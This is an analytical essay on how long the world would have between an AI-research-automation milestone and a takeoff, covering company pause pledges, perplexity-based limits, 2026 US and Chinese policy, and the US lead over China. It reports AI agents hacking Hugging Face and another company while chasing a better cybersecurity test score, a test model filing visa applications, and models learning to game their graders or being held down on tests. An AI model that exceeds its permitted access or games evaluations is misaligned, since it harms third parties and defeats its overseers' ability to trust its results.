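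The last condition prevents companies from successively undercutting each other's safeguards. Still, it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of its least careful competitor. On a hypothetical scale of safeguards from 0 to 10, if OpenAI requires 8 and a rival releases its model at 3, OpenAI could in principle go down to 4. For a Critical model, lower requirements could also end the halt sooner.

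Anthropic promises to delay if it is well ahead, or if every competitor near it is careful. Several companies now release leading models within months of each other, and if just one of them were careless, neither promise would apply. If the company in the example has a careless competitor two months behind it, these conditions don't oblige it to use its remaining four months. Both promises also require clear or strong evidence about what competitors are doing, which is hard to get while companies keep their newest models secret.

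### Would pausing alone achieve anything?

The companies respond that a developer that pauses alone only gives the lead to another. Google DeepMind similarly says that some of its own precautions would protect society only if all relevant organisations adopted them.

If the leading company pauses and its rivals continue at the same pace, the pause extends the lead time by at most the gap between the leader and its closest rival. Suppose the leader is twelve months from takeoff and its closest rival is fourteen months away. If the leader pauses for six months, the rival gets there first, in month fourteen, so the pause adds two months to the lead time. If the rival were only two weeks behind, the same pause would add two weeks.

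The reply depends, though, on the rival's behaviour staying the same. A company that gave up revenue and its lead because of what it had seen in its own model would give a far more believable warning than any report. Other companies might ignore it, or governments might finally act on it. Rivals that learn from the leader's published models might also slow down a little if it stopped publishing them. Nobody has tested this with a model past one of these research thresholds, so both sides are guessing how rivals would respond.

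All the companies can also use this argument at the same time. Each can decline to stop because the others won't, even if all of them would prefer a joint pause. Hassabis and Amodei have both said they would support one. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models can likewise fail to stop when all of them would prefer to stop together. Anthropic has concluded that third parties should oversee all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. It has since made some commitments of its own about training delays and waiting periods.

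### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

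If every leading company adopted such thresholds, that would answer the objection to pausing alone. If there were four thresholds between a milestone and the takeoff, and each company needed two extra months of safety work at each, the lead time would grow by eight months. It would grow by less if companies could do the safety work in advance, and hardly at all if each company judged its own safeguards and approved them immediately.

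The limits also need a measure of ability that companies can't argue about for months. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next word. (In practice it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Perplexity depends on the probabilities p that it gave to the words that actually came next:

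perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives the right word a probability of 1/2 and the next one 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words, so a lower perplexity is better.

A threshold based on perplexity would avoid much of the vagueness in the companies' own thresholds. Perplexity is a single number that takes little compute to measure, and it changes smoothly as models improve, so a regulator could see a limit approaching. But it is an odd way to compare AI with people, because Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models were already better than humans at predicting the next token. A limit would therefore have to specify how far beyond humans a model may go, and nobody knows which perplexity score corresponds to a dangerous ability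 in AI research.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan knows the measure well because he led the 2020 research showing that text prediction improves predictably with more data and computing power. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

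### Why a yardstick changes what developers build

Modern models learn in two main stages. In pre-training, they learn to predict huge amounts of text, which directly lowers perplexity. In reinforcement learning, they attempt tasks, such as fixing a program, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. This second stage can make a model a much better programmer without improving its prediction of ordinary text, and may make that prediction worse.

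A limit on perplexity would therefore restrict pre-training but not reinforcement learning. Suppose a company spends 70 of every 100 units of computing power on pre-training and 30 on reinforcement learning, all equally productive, and a limit makes it cut pre-training to 50. If the 20 units it moves to reinforcement learning are three quarters as productive there, its overall progress slows by only 5%, which adds less than three weeks to a twelve-month lead time. Someone judging the company's progress by its perplexity score would think it had slowed far more.

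Shifting more of the training into reinforcement learning could also make models less safe. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model may learn to get high scores from whatever is grading it instead of doing what its developers wanted. OpenAI already tracks how often GPT-6 Astra reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. A rule that caused this shift might add a few weeks of lead time but make the models harder to trust.

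A company close to a limit would want its model to do badly on the test, and it could also easily game the score. It could leave the kind of text the test uses out of the training data, or submit the version of its model that predicts text worst. If the score is an average per token, it depends on how the company splits text into tokens. Measuring per character would fix the token problem, and inspectors could choose fresh text for each test, but they would need access to the company's models to check the rest.

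Nvidia did much the same when it slowed only the chip features that the export rules measured. A model may also score too low without its developer cheating. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its safety tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. It thought the effect was small. But a company that benefits from a low score has little reason to look for such mistakes.

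Using several measures would make a threshold harder to game, since a company would have to hold down its scores on coding, research tasks and text prediction while still building a useful product. Keeping some tests secret would also help, but companies would then find it harder to plan for a limit and would have to trust whoever ran the tests.

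## The self-improvement warnings of 2026 and the replies from Washington and Beijing

OpenAI proposed its shared limits near the end of a year in which AI companies and their staff had repeatedly warned that AI might soon build its own successors. Government reactions to these warnings are the closest thing so far to a real test of whether published warnings make states hurry. None of the American government's main replies slowed AI research or clearly sped it up. They mostly dealt with hacking and other misbehaviour by AI systems. The government had also set out to beat China well before the warnings appeared. Beijing's reaction is harder to judge than Washington's.

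The dates already settle some of the argument, because a warning can't have caused a reply that came before it:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Government reply |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Anthropic reports early signs of AI speeding up AI research | |
| 14 May | | American and Chinese delegations discuss AI guardrails in Beijing |
| 2 June | | President Trump signs an order on voluntary review of new models |
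| 4 June | Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself* | |
| 23 June | | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls China getting ahead the biggest AI risk |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its agents hacked other companies | |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | |
| September | | The United States and China agree on a hotline for AI incidents |
| 29 September | | Trump and six AI companies sign a safety accord |
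| 15 October | | The White House's Super Intelligence Force starts work |

### What Anthropic reported in June

In early May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Four weeks later, Clark and Marina Favaro published the evidence, much of it from inside Anthropic, in the company's *When AI builds itself*.

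As of May, the AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the newest model as without AI. Favaro and Clark thought that figure was probably somewhat high too.

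Even a true eightfold gain in coding would not make research eight times faster. Favaro and Clark refer to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a job speeds up:

overall speed = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the original working time that speeds up, and k is how many times faster that part gets. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole project runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the project's speed. Anthropic had already run into this limit, because its staff could no longer review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

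The evidence on research itself is more striking but has larger caveats. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 its model achieved a threefold speedup on average, and by April 2026 a newer one, Claude Mythos Preview, achieved about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. These speedups depend heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't carry over to real training runs.

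In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

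Choosing what to do next remains the main human contribution. Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments from real work when a person had chosen a poor next step, and asked models for a better one. A Claude judge preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time, and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. This comparison favors the models because the researchers selected human mistakes. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

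By these figures, Anthropic had not reached the Automated Coder milestone, since it still needed engineers to direct and review Claude's work. A government that took the essay's warning seriously in June therefore had the whole lead time ahead of it, plus however long it would take to fully automate coding.

### A request for brakes

Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and they expected Anthropic to use that option if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) described their essay as urging an industry-wide pause, which is more than they asked for.

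They also explained why nobody can carry out such a pause yet. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. They would have to agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly carried on could take the lead. Countries have built weapons inspection systems before, but it took them decades. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to discuss recursive self-improvement with lawmakers in the following months.

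A much more concrete warning came in July, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents had also hacked at least one other company while trying to score better on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

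A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, including those of chief executives and chief scientists. A few days later, Willison reported 1,324 and named Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI among the signers.

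In an open letter that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, employees of frontier AI labs warned that automated research might accelerate AI progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company and said, in a statement thezvi reproduces, that AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it.

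Like Favaro and Clark, the signers wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now, which made the letter easy to sign. Their request is also a fairly precise test of Washington's response, because a government could grant it by funding verification research or opening talks on verification, without delaying any model.

State politicians went a little further. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI wrote to the developers. In the letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called the models' recent behaviour a "warning shot" and urged the companies to pace development together until safety research caught up. The letter imposed no new duty on the companies.

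### The review order that came too early

Trump signed the order on 2 June, two days before Anthropic's essay appeared, so it cannot have been a reply to the essay. Clark's forecast in May probably did not prompt the order either. The White House had planned the signing for 21 May, only two weeks after it, so officials must already have been drafting the order when the forecast came out.

The legal analysis site Mondaq traces the order to new models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The text of the order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, supports this account, since most of the tasks it gives government agencies concern cyber defence. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier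 models". A model that could automate AI research would qualify only if it were also good at hacking, although a model that programs very well probably would be.

The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) pointed out that a company can release its model before officials have finished testing it.

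Fear of losing the race weakened the order before Trump signed it. The original draft gave the government 90 days, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, and the White House called off the May ceremony over concerns about American competitiveness. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reported that Trump had changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology industry figures. This is the clearest case in 2026 of competition making a government less willing to slow AI down, and the June warning played no part in it.

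Taking part could still delay some releases, as Tech Times noted, because developers may need to make time for the government's tests and examine any weaknesses officials find. But as with the EU's rules, a company could keep using the model for research in the meantime, so the delay would do little to lengthen lead time. Suppose a twelve-month lead time includes four generations of models, each of which spends a month under government review. If developers could not use the models during review, the lead time would grow by up to four months, but under the order it need not grow at all. A release delay might even speed up research slightly if the company used chips for experiments that would otherwise have served customers.

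### What Washington did after the warnings

Bessent spoke about the race with China both before and after Anthropic's essay. On 14 May he said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China, and that he didn't want to stifle innovation, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. On 23 June, almost three weeks after the essay, he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

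Bessent had held nearly the same view before the essay appeared. If falling behind is the biggest risk, the United States shouldn't pause unless China does too, and nobody could yet verify that China had paused. Companies use the same argument to defend their refusal to pause alone. Bessent's words may still have discouraged officials from considering a slowdown.

The largest official response came on 29 September, when Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Trump ordered the change of term the same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".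 *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that it leaves room for later legislation.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Audits and board meetings take up some staff time, but they don't limit how fast a company may develop AI or give companies the tools for pacing that their employees requested in July.

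The accord followed both the July break-in and the employees' letter, and either may have contributed to it. The break-in seems the more likely cause, because internal controls and audits are a natural response to agents that have escaped from a test. A government worried about recursive self-improvement would instead want to know how much research AI is doing.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Its heads were the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The group adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

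The SI Force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days after the charter's adoption, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at its first meeting the force commissioned a report on AI risk and discussed no new laws or rules. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". Research automation is not listed separately, but it could fall under the last heading.

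A deadline of 120 days is quick for a government, but it would be a third of a twelve-month lead time. If a company had fully automated its coding on the day the 120 days began, the administration could have spent the first four months of its lead time deciding what to do. The 31 December deadline for developers to hire outside auditors is tighter, but meeting it would not require them to slow down.

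The SI Force shows that an incident can get quick attention. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and its leaders warned the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the defence department, is to build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and similar problems. If developers also had to report how much of their research was done by AI, the government could learn of a milestone months before the public did. That would let the government use more of the lead time, but would not make it longer.

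### What Beijing did

Beijing made its best-known AI commitments before the 2026 warnings, so they can't be reactions to anything Anthropic wrote that year. China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, with a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. The plan puts more weight on spreading AI through the economy than on being first to superintelligence, so Chinese officials may not want the same thing from AI as American officials do.

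In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal and said that AI would reach it by learning to improve itself. Chinese companies therefore knew about recursive self-improvement before the essay of June 2026. At most, they learned from it that an American rival was further along than they had thought.

If the warnings had made Beijing hurry, likely signs in the months after June would be new money for research compute, earlier target dates, or a sudden welcome for the American chips that the government had been discouraging companies from buying. Increased spending alone would prove little, because Chinese companies already had commercial reasons to expand. Beijing could also begin a crash programme in secret, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, in which case no official plan would mention it.

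The two governments started talks before the June essay. Lawder reported that at the Beijing summit in May, the delegations discussed guardrails for AI and planned a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Rivals can easily agree on this goal because neither has to slow down its own AI development to keep models away from criminals and terrorists.

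Around the state visit in September, the two governments also agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. If escaped agents from an American company had broken into a Chinese one in July, Chinese officials might have taken it for an attack by the American government, and a phone call could have cleared that up. The July break-in was an obvious argument for a hotline, but the summit in May had already put AI on the agenda, so the governments might have agreed on one anyway. A hotline doesn't slow development, but it might make a later agreement to slow down easier if officials got used to exchanging truthful reports about their own companies' accidents.

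### Prize, danger or advertisement

People drew very different conclusions from the same warnings, one of which was that a great prize was getting close. The American government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race that the country intends to win, and promises "economic and security rewards" to whoever builds the largest AI industry. Parts of Anthropic's essay support this view, since a company that can use each model to help build the next has an advantage that may grow. The race models discussed earlier suggest that news that the goal is near encourages people to hurry, unless it also convinces them that hurrying is dangerous.

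But the American policies that most clearly served the race were already in place. The website lists July 2025 orders on faster permits for data centres and on exporting American AI technology, and a November 2025 order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science. The administration had been acting on the idea of a prize for almost a year before Anthropic published its figures, so the 2026 warnings may have strengthened that idea but can't have started the policy.

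Others, including the signers of "Pacing the Frontier", treated the warnings as grounds for talks. Bessent combined this view with the idea of a prize, telling CNBC in May that America's lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all. If he is right, the United States has to keep racing to have something to bargain with. By the same logic, China would do better to catch up before it signs anything. Each side could sincerely favour an agreement and still want another year of rapid progress first.

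Sceptics saw marketing in the essay. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune put its value at almost $1 trillion. A claim that its product had made its engineers several times more productive would appeal to investors. The newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the essay. The analyst Michael Spencer said in the same article that the latest very large funding rounds had gone to start-ups working on recursive self-improvement.

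A company that only wanted to advertise would hardly have said that its most impressive number was overstated. OpenAI also had nothing to gain from announcing that its agents had hacked other companies. The employees' letter is weaker evidence of sincerity, because many employees own shares and the letter committed nobody to anything. Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down if everyone else verifiably did is also weaker evidence, because nobody could verify such a slowdown in June and the statement therefore didn't require the company to do anything.

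Washington's response fits none of these views very well. The administration reacted mainly to past events, such as models finding serious software flaws or a test model filing visa applications. Officials can investigate an incident and blame someone for it, but a warning about research automation gives them only a trend line and a forecast, which experts dispute. If governments generally behave like this, they may not act on a milestone until automated research has caused visible harm, and by then much of the lead time could be gone.

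### Threatening sabotage instead of racing

A state that takes a warning seriously can race, talk or try to stop its rival. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described the third option in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The paper argues that if one country were about to build superintelligence, its rivals would expect it either to dominate them or to lose control of the system. Either outcome would threaten their survival, so they would try to sabotage the project first.

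Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival could begin by spying and covertly interfering with training runs, then move to overt cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The three think the great powers are already in this position, whether or not their governments admit it. If each government knows that rushing to build superintelligence would provoke an attack, it may decide not to try.

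The effect of a warning on a would-be saboteur can be put in simple terms. Sabotage is worth the risk if:

q × p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the rival's project would end in domination or disaster, L is the loss if it did, q is the chance that sabotage would prevent this, and c is the expected loss from retaliation. For illustration, let L be 100, q one half and c 20. Before any warning, the state puts p at 10%, so sabotage prevents an expected loss of only 5 and the state does nothing. A convincing warning raises p to 50%, so sabotage now prevents an expected loss of 25, which is more than the 20 expected from retaliation.

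By this reasoning, a published milestone could lengthen the lead time, because the leading country might hold back to avoid being attacked. If the threat failed to deter it and the rival attacked, the gain might be small. In the invented twelve-month example, an attack that halved a developer's speed for three months would add only six weeks. A threat that deterred a whole country from the final stage could add years, but only while both sides believed the threat was real.

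The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several ways. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but nobody has defined the point at which ordinary AI research becomes a bid for domination. Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for research automation, even though it has full access to its own models. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement without that access, perhaps within a few months.

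A takeoff would also be fairly easy to hide. If better software drives it, it could happen inside data centres that look unchanged. Copies of a model's weights can survive the destruction of any one building, though the developer would still need enough chips to run them. A government that expected sabotage might also spread out its data centres and keep its progress secret, which would leave the public without warning as well.

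The most extreme form of the threat is not very credible either, since a missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. To make the standoff safer, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments spell out how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities and allow some form of inspection. Inspections would help a good deal, but governments that trusted each other enough to allow them might also be able to agree to a slowdown without the threat.

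The official replies of 2026 contain no open threat of this kind. This is only weak evidence against covert sabotage, because a government would deny it and a company might mistake it for a technical fault. The July break-in also makes the theory harder to apply, because it showed that AI agents can attack a company without any government ordering it. A laboratory under attack could no longer assume a rival state was responsible, and a government that retaliated on that assumption might start a conflict over an attack caused by someone else's failed test.

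## How much of its lead over China the United States could spend on a slowdown

A government that takes a warning seriously could also slow down its own AI companies and let its rival get closer. If the United States is six months ahead of China, its companies can do six extra months of safety work before the takeoff and still get there first. Once China catches up, its speed determines when the takeoff comes, so a one-sided slowdown can't gain more time than the lead allows. AI Futures Project puts that limit at "at most a year or so". Bessent, who has called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk, would presumably not want to give up any of the lead.

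### How far ahead the United States is

AI Futures Project estimates, by judgement rather than calculation, that America's raw capability lead over China is four to eight months. Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the gap between them is a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

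*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the day each open-weight model came out with the first day a public closed model had matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The measured lag depends heavily on the date of the reading, since it grows by a day every day and drops when a new model appears. Kimi's initial lag was only about 52 days if counted from 23 October, when Moonshot started selling access to the model, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

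Other estimates come from Epoch AI, the think tank Institute for Progress, a comparison called *How far behind are open models?* and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*:

| Source | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | 4 to 8 months | Judgement of raw capability |
| Institute for Progress, August 2026 | About 8 months | Past trends for Chinese and open-weight models |
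| Epoch AI | 4 months, the average since January 2026 | An index that combines many tests |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months, or 4 to 6 | Private tests, or public ones |
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months | One index, on one day |
| Asia Society | 2 to 3 months | Recent market data |

Some of the disagreement probably arises because some tests are private and others are public. Developers can train for public questions, deliberately or not, so public tests tend to make trailing models look better than they are. All of these measurements also exclude unreleased models. Fist and Khan point out that American companies appear to use such models internally for weeks or months. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models.

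For a slowdown, the time China would need to catch up if the United States stopped is a more useful number than the lead itself. AI Futures Project estimates that this would take about a year, which is longer than the lead because much of China's progress depends on American work. If China needed twelve months to close a six-month gap on its own, it would be moving at half its present speed. The same twelve months would imply a third of its present speed for a four-month gap and two thirds for an eight-month gap.

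### Why a slower leader may slow its follower

Chinese developers can use American progress by adopting algorithms that American researchers discovered, by stealing a model's weights, or by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. In a joint advisory, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say that it significantly shortens their development times. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would gain less from distilling them.

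The blog post *America First* argues that if Chinese progress follows American progress closely enough, the United States could slow AI down everywhere without a treaty. The post acknowledges that this is speculation and that someone would first have to measure how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. It also suggests that American companies might slow their public releases much more than their internal progress. That would probably preserve their lead but add little lead time before a takeoff, which depends on what companies do internally.

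Events in autumn 2026 provided a crude test of whether Chinese developers depend on distillation. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) writes that they released no major flagship model for more than two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. Many people took this as proof that they couldn't manage without distillation. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which was set to cut the gap between the best open and closed models on one index from 12 points to 3. 佘 calls this a direct counterexample, and it is evidence against total dependence. But Moonshot could have collected distilled data before the defences improved, so we can't tell from this episode how much distillation contributed.

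### A leader at half speed

The following numbers are illustrative. Let one unit be the progress that American companies make in a month at full speed, and suppose China is six units behind. China's speed has one part that it can manage alone, a, and another that depends on the American speed, u:

China's speed = a + (1 − a) × u

If a is 0.5 and the United States goes at full speed (u = 1), China also goes at full speed and stays six units behind. If the United States halts, China slows to half speed and catches up after twelve months, which matches AI Futures Project's estimate of the catch-up time.

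If the United States instead goes at half speed, China goes at 0.75. The gap then closes by a quarter of a unit a month, so China catches up after 24 months. In the invented case of a twelve-month lead time, both countries would reach takeoff after 24 months, so the United States would have used its whole lead over China to delay takeoff by twelve months.

That the answer is again twelve months is no accident. In this model:

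time until China draws level = catch-up time ÷ (1 − u)

If the United States slows to a fraction u of full speed, it gives up 1 − u units of progress each month, and the total it can give up equals the catch-up time whatever the value of u. Halting for one year uses as much of the lead as going at half speed for two. But a mild slowdown may end before it uses the whole lead. At three-quarters speed, American companies would cross the twelve units in 16 months, only four more than at full speed.

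The amount of time for sale depends heavily on how much China can do alone:

| China's speed without American help (a) | Catch-up time if the US halts | Time to draw level if the US goes at half speed | Most the US can add before losing its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 0.25 | 24 months | 48 months | 24 months |

The first row represents the usual argument against a unilateral pause, which assumes that the rival continues as before. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

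Better security could preserve more of the lead. Suppose American companies spend the first six months at half speed protecting their models, and this halves the help China gets from them. China's speed then falls from 0.75 to 0.625. The takeoff still comes after 24 months, but the United States reaches it more than two units ahead instead of level with China. This is why AI Futures Project thinks slowing down while improving security might leave the United States with a larger lead at superhuman levels than racing would.

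The comparison favors a slowdown even more if theft of model weights is likely. According to the Institute for Progress, well-resourced state hackers can already steal model weights from AI companies, and foreign governments would especially want the weights of a model that could automate AI research. A successful theft would wipe out a lead of six units as easily as a lead of three. A country that races with poor security may therefore lose its lead without gaining any extra time.

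### Nine times the chips

All of this treats the lead as a number of months. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's lasting advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's. Parrack assumes that slowing down is good for safety and asks only whether the United States can do it without losing its lead.

A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some experiments must wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that when the two companies' models are equally good, 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root. In that case, the American company could match its rival's research speed with about 29% of its research compute and use the rest for safety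 and security. It could also do research with twice as much compute as its rival, which would put it ahead and still leave some for safety and security.

With 29% of its research compute, the American company would move at just over half its full speed. That is about as fast as China would move alone if AI Futures Project is right about the catch-up time. These two rough estimates may agree by luck, but together they suggest that if American companies could stop all copying and theft, they could go at roughly half speed and keep their lead for as long as their advantage in chips lasted. While the copying continues, their lead at half speed would shrink by a quarter of a unit each month in the example above.

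Parrack also argues that with nine times China's computing power, the United States could run about nine times as many AI systems, enough to set several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other uses (8.5 units to China's 0.5). RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had already compared AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on a country's computing power.

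The argument about numbers works only while the two countries' models are about equally capable. Nine mediocre hackers may not stop one brilliant one, so the United States could not rely on numbers if a slowdown let China's models get far ahead. Parrack's point about wasted time is more modest and probably sounder. Failed training runs and misbehaving models have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, so a steadier pace may slow progress less than it seems to.

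America's ninefold or tenfold advantage in chips has so far produced a lead of only several months. The Institute for Progress blames this partly on weak export controls. It estimates that America has a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI computing power, but Chinese companies also get foreign chips through approved sales, smuggling, overseas factories and rented data centres. The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand.

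The institute estimates that the United States leads by eight months and that tighter controls could add several more. It also cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about another seven. It thinks the lead could grow to more than two years in the best case. That would require nearly everything to go right, since the current lead and the two gains add up to somewhat less than two years unless "several" means a large number of months.

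A reader of Fist and Khan's essay objected that extending the lead seems to contradict the aim of slowing down. The institute's proposals mostly avoid this contradiction because they would hold China back rather than speed up the United States, though that is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials.

### The case against slowing down alone

To slow down safely, the United States has to know how large its lead is. Published models show only what Chinese companies have chosen to release, and a secret government project might release nothing. Suppose American officials believe the lead is six units when it is really three, and China gains half a unit a month during a halt. If they order a nine-month halt, expecting to stay ahead, China catches up after six months and is 1.5 units ahead by the end. The Institute for Progress wants intelligence agencies to track foreign data centres as they track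 nuclear material, using satellite images, intercepted communications and chip sales records. Large data centres are hard to hide, but finding one doesn't show how good its models are.

China may also make more of its own chips. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that restricting chip sales gives American companies only a handful of years before China develops advanced manufacturing. In a separate essay, AI Futures Project expected SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, though China might make significant amounts of its own hardware if the United States enforced its sanctions poorly. Asia Society says the gap between the two countries' models narrowed from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three, despite the chip controls. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the belief that America can lock in its advantage.

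Besides chips, AI development also depends on energy, data and talent, which ARI's *The Weakest Link* counts among China's strengths. American data centres add to the lead only if they have power. China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States last year, the Institute for Progress notes, and in 2025 it added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity.

These objections are stronger against a long slowdown than a short one. A country that makes one-fiftieth as much computing power is unlikely to close the gap in a year, but it might in ten. If the chip advantage is going to shrink anyway, the United States also has some reason to use it soon.

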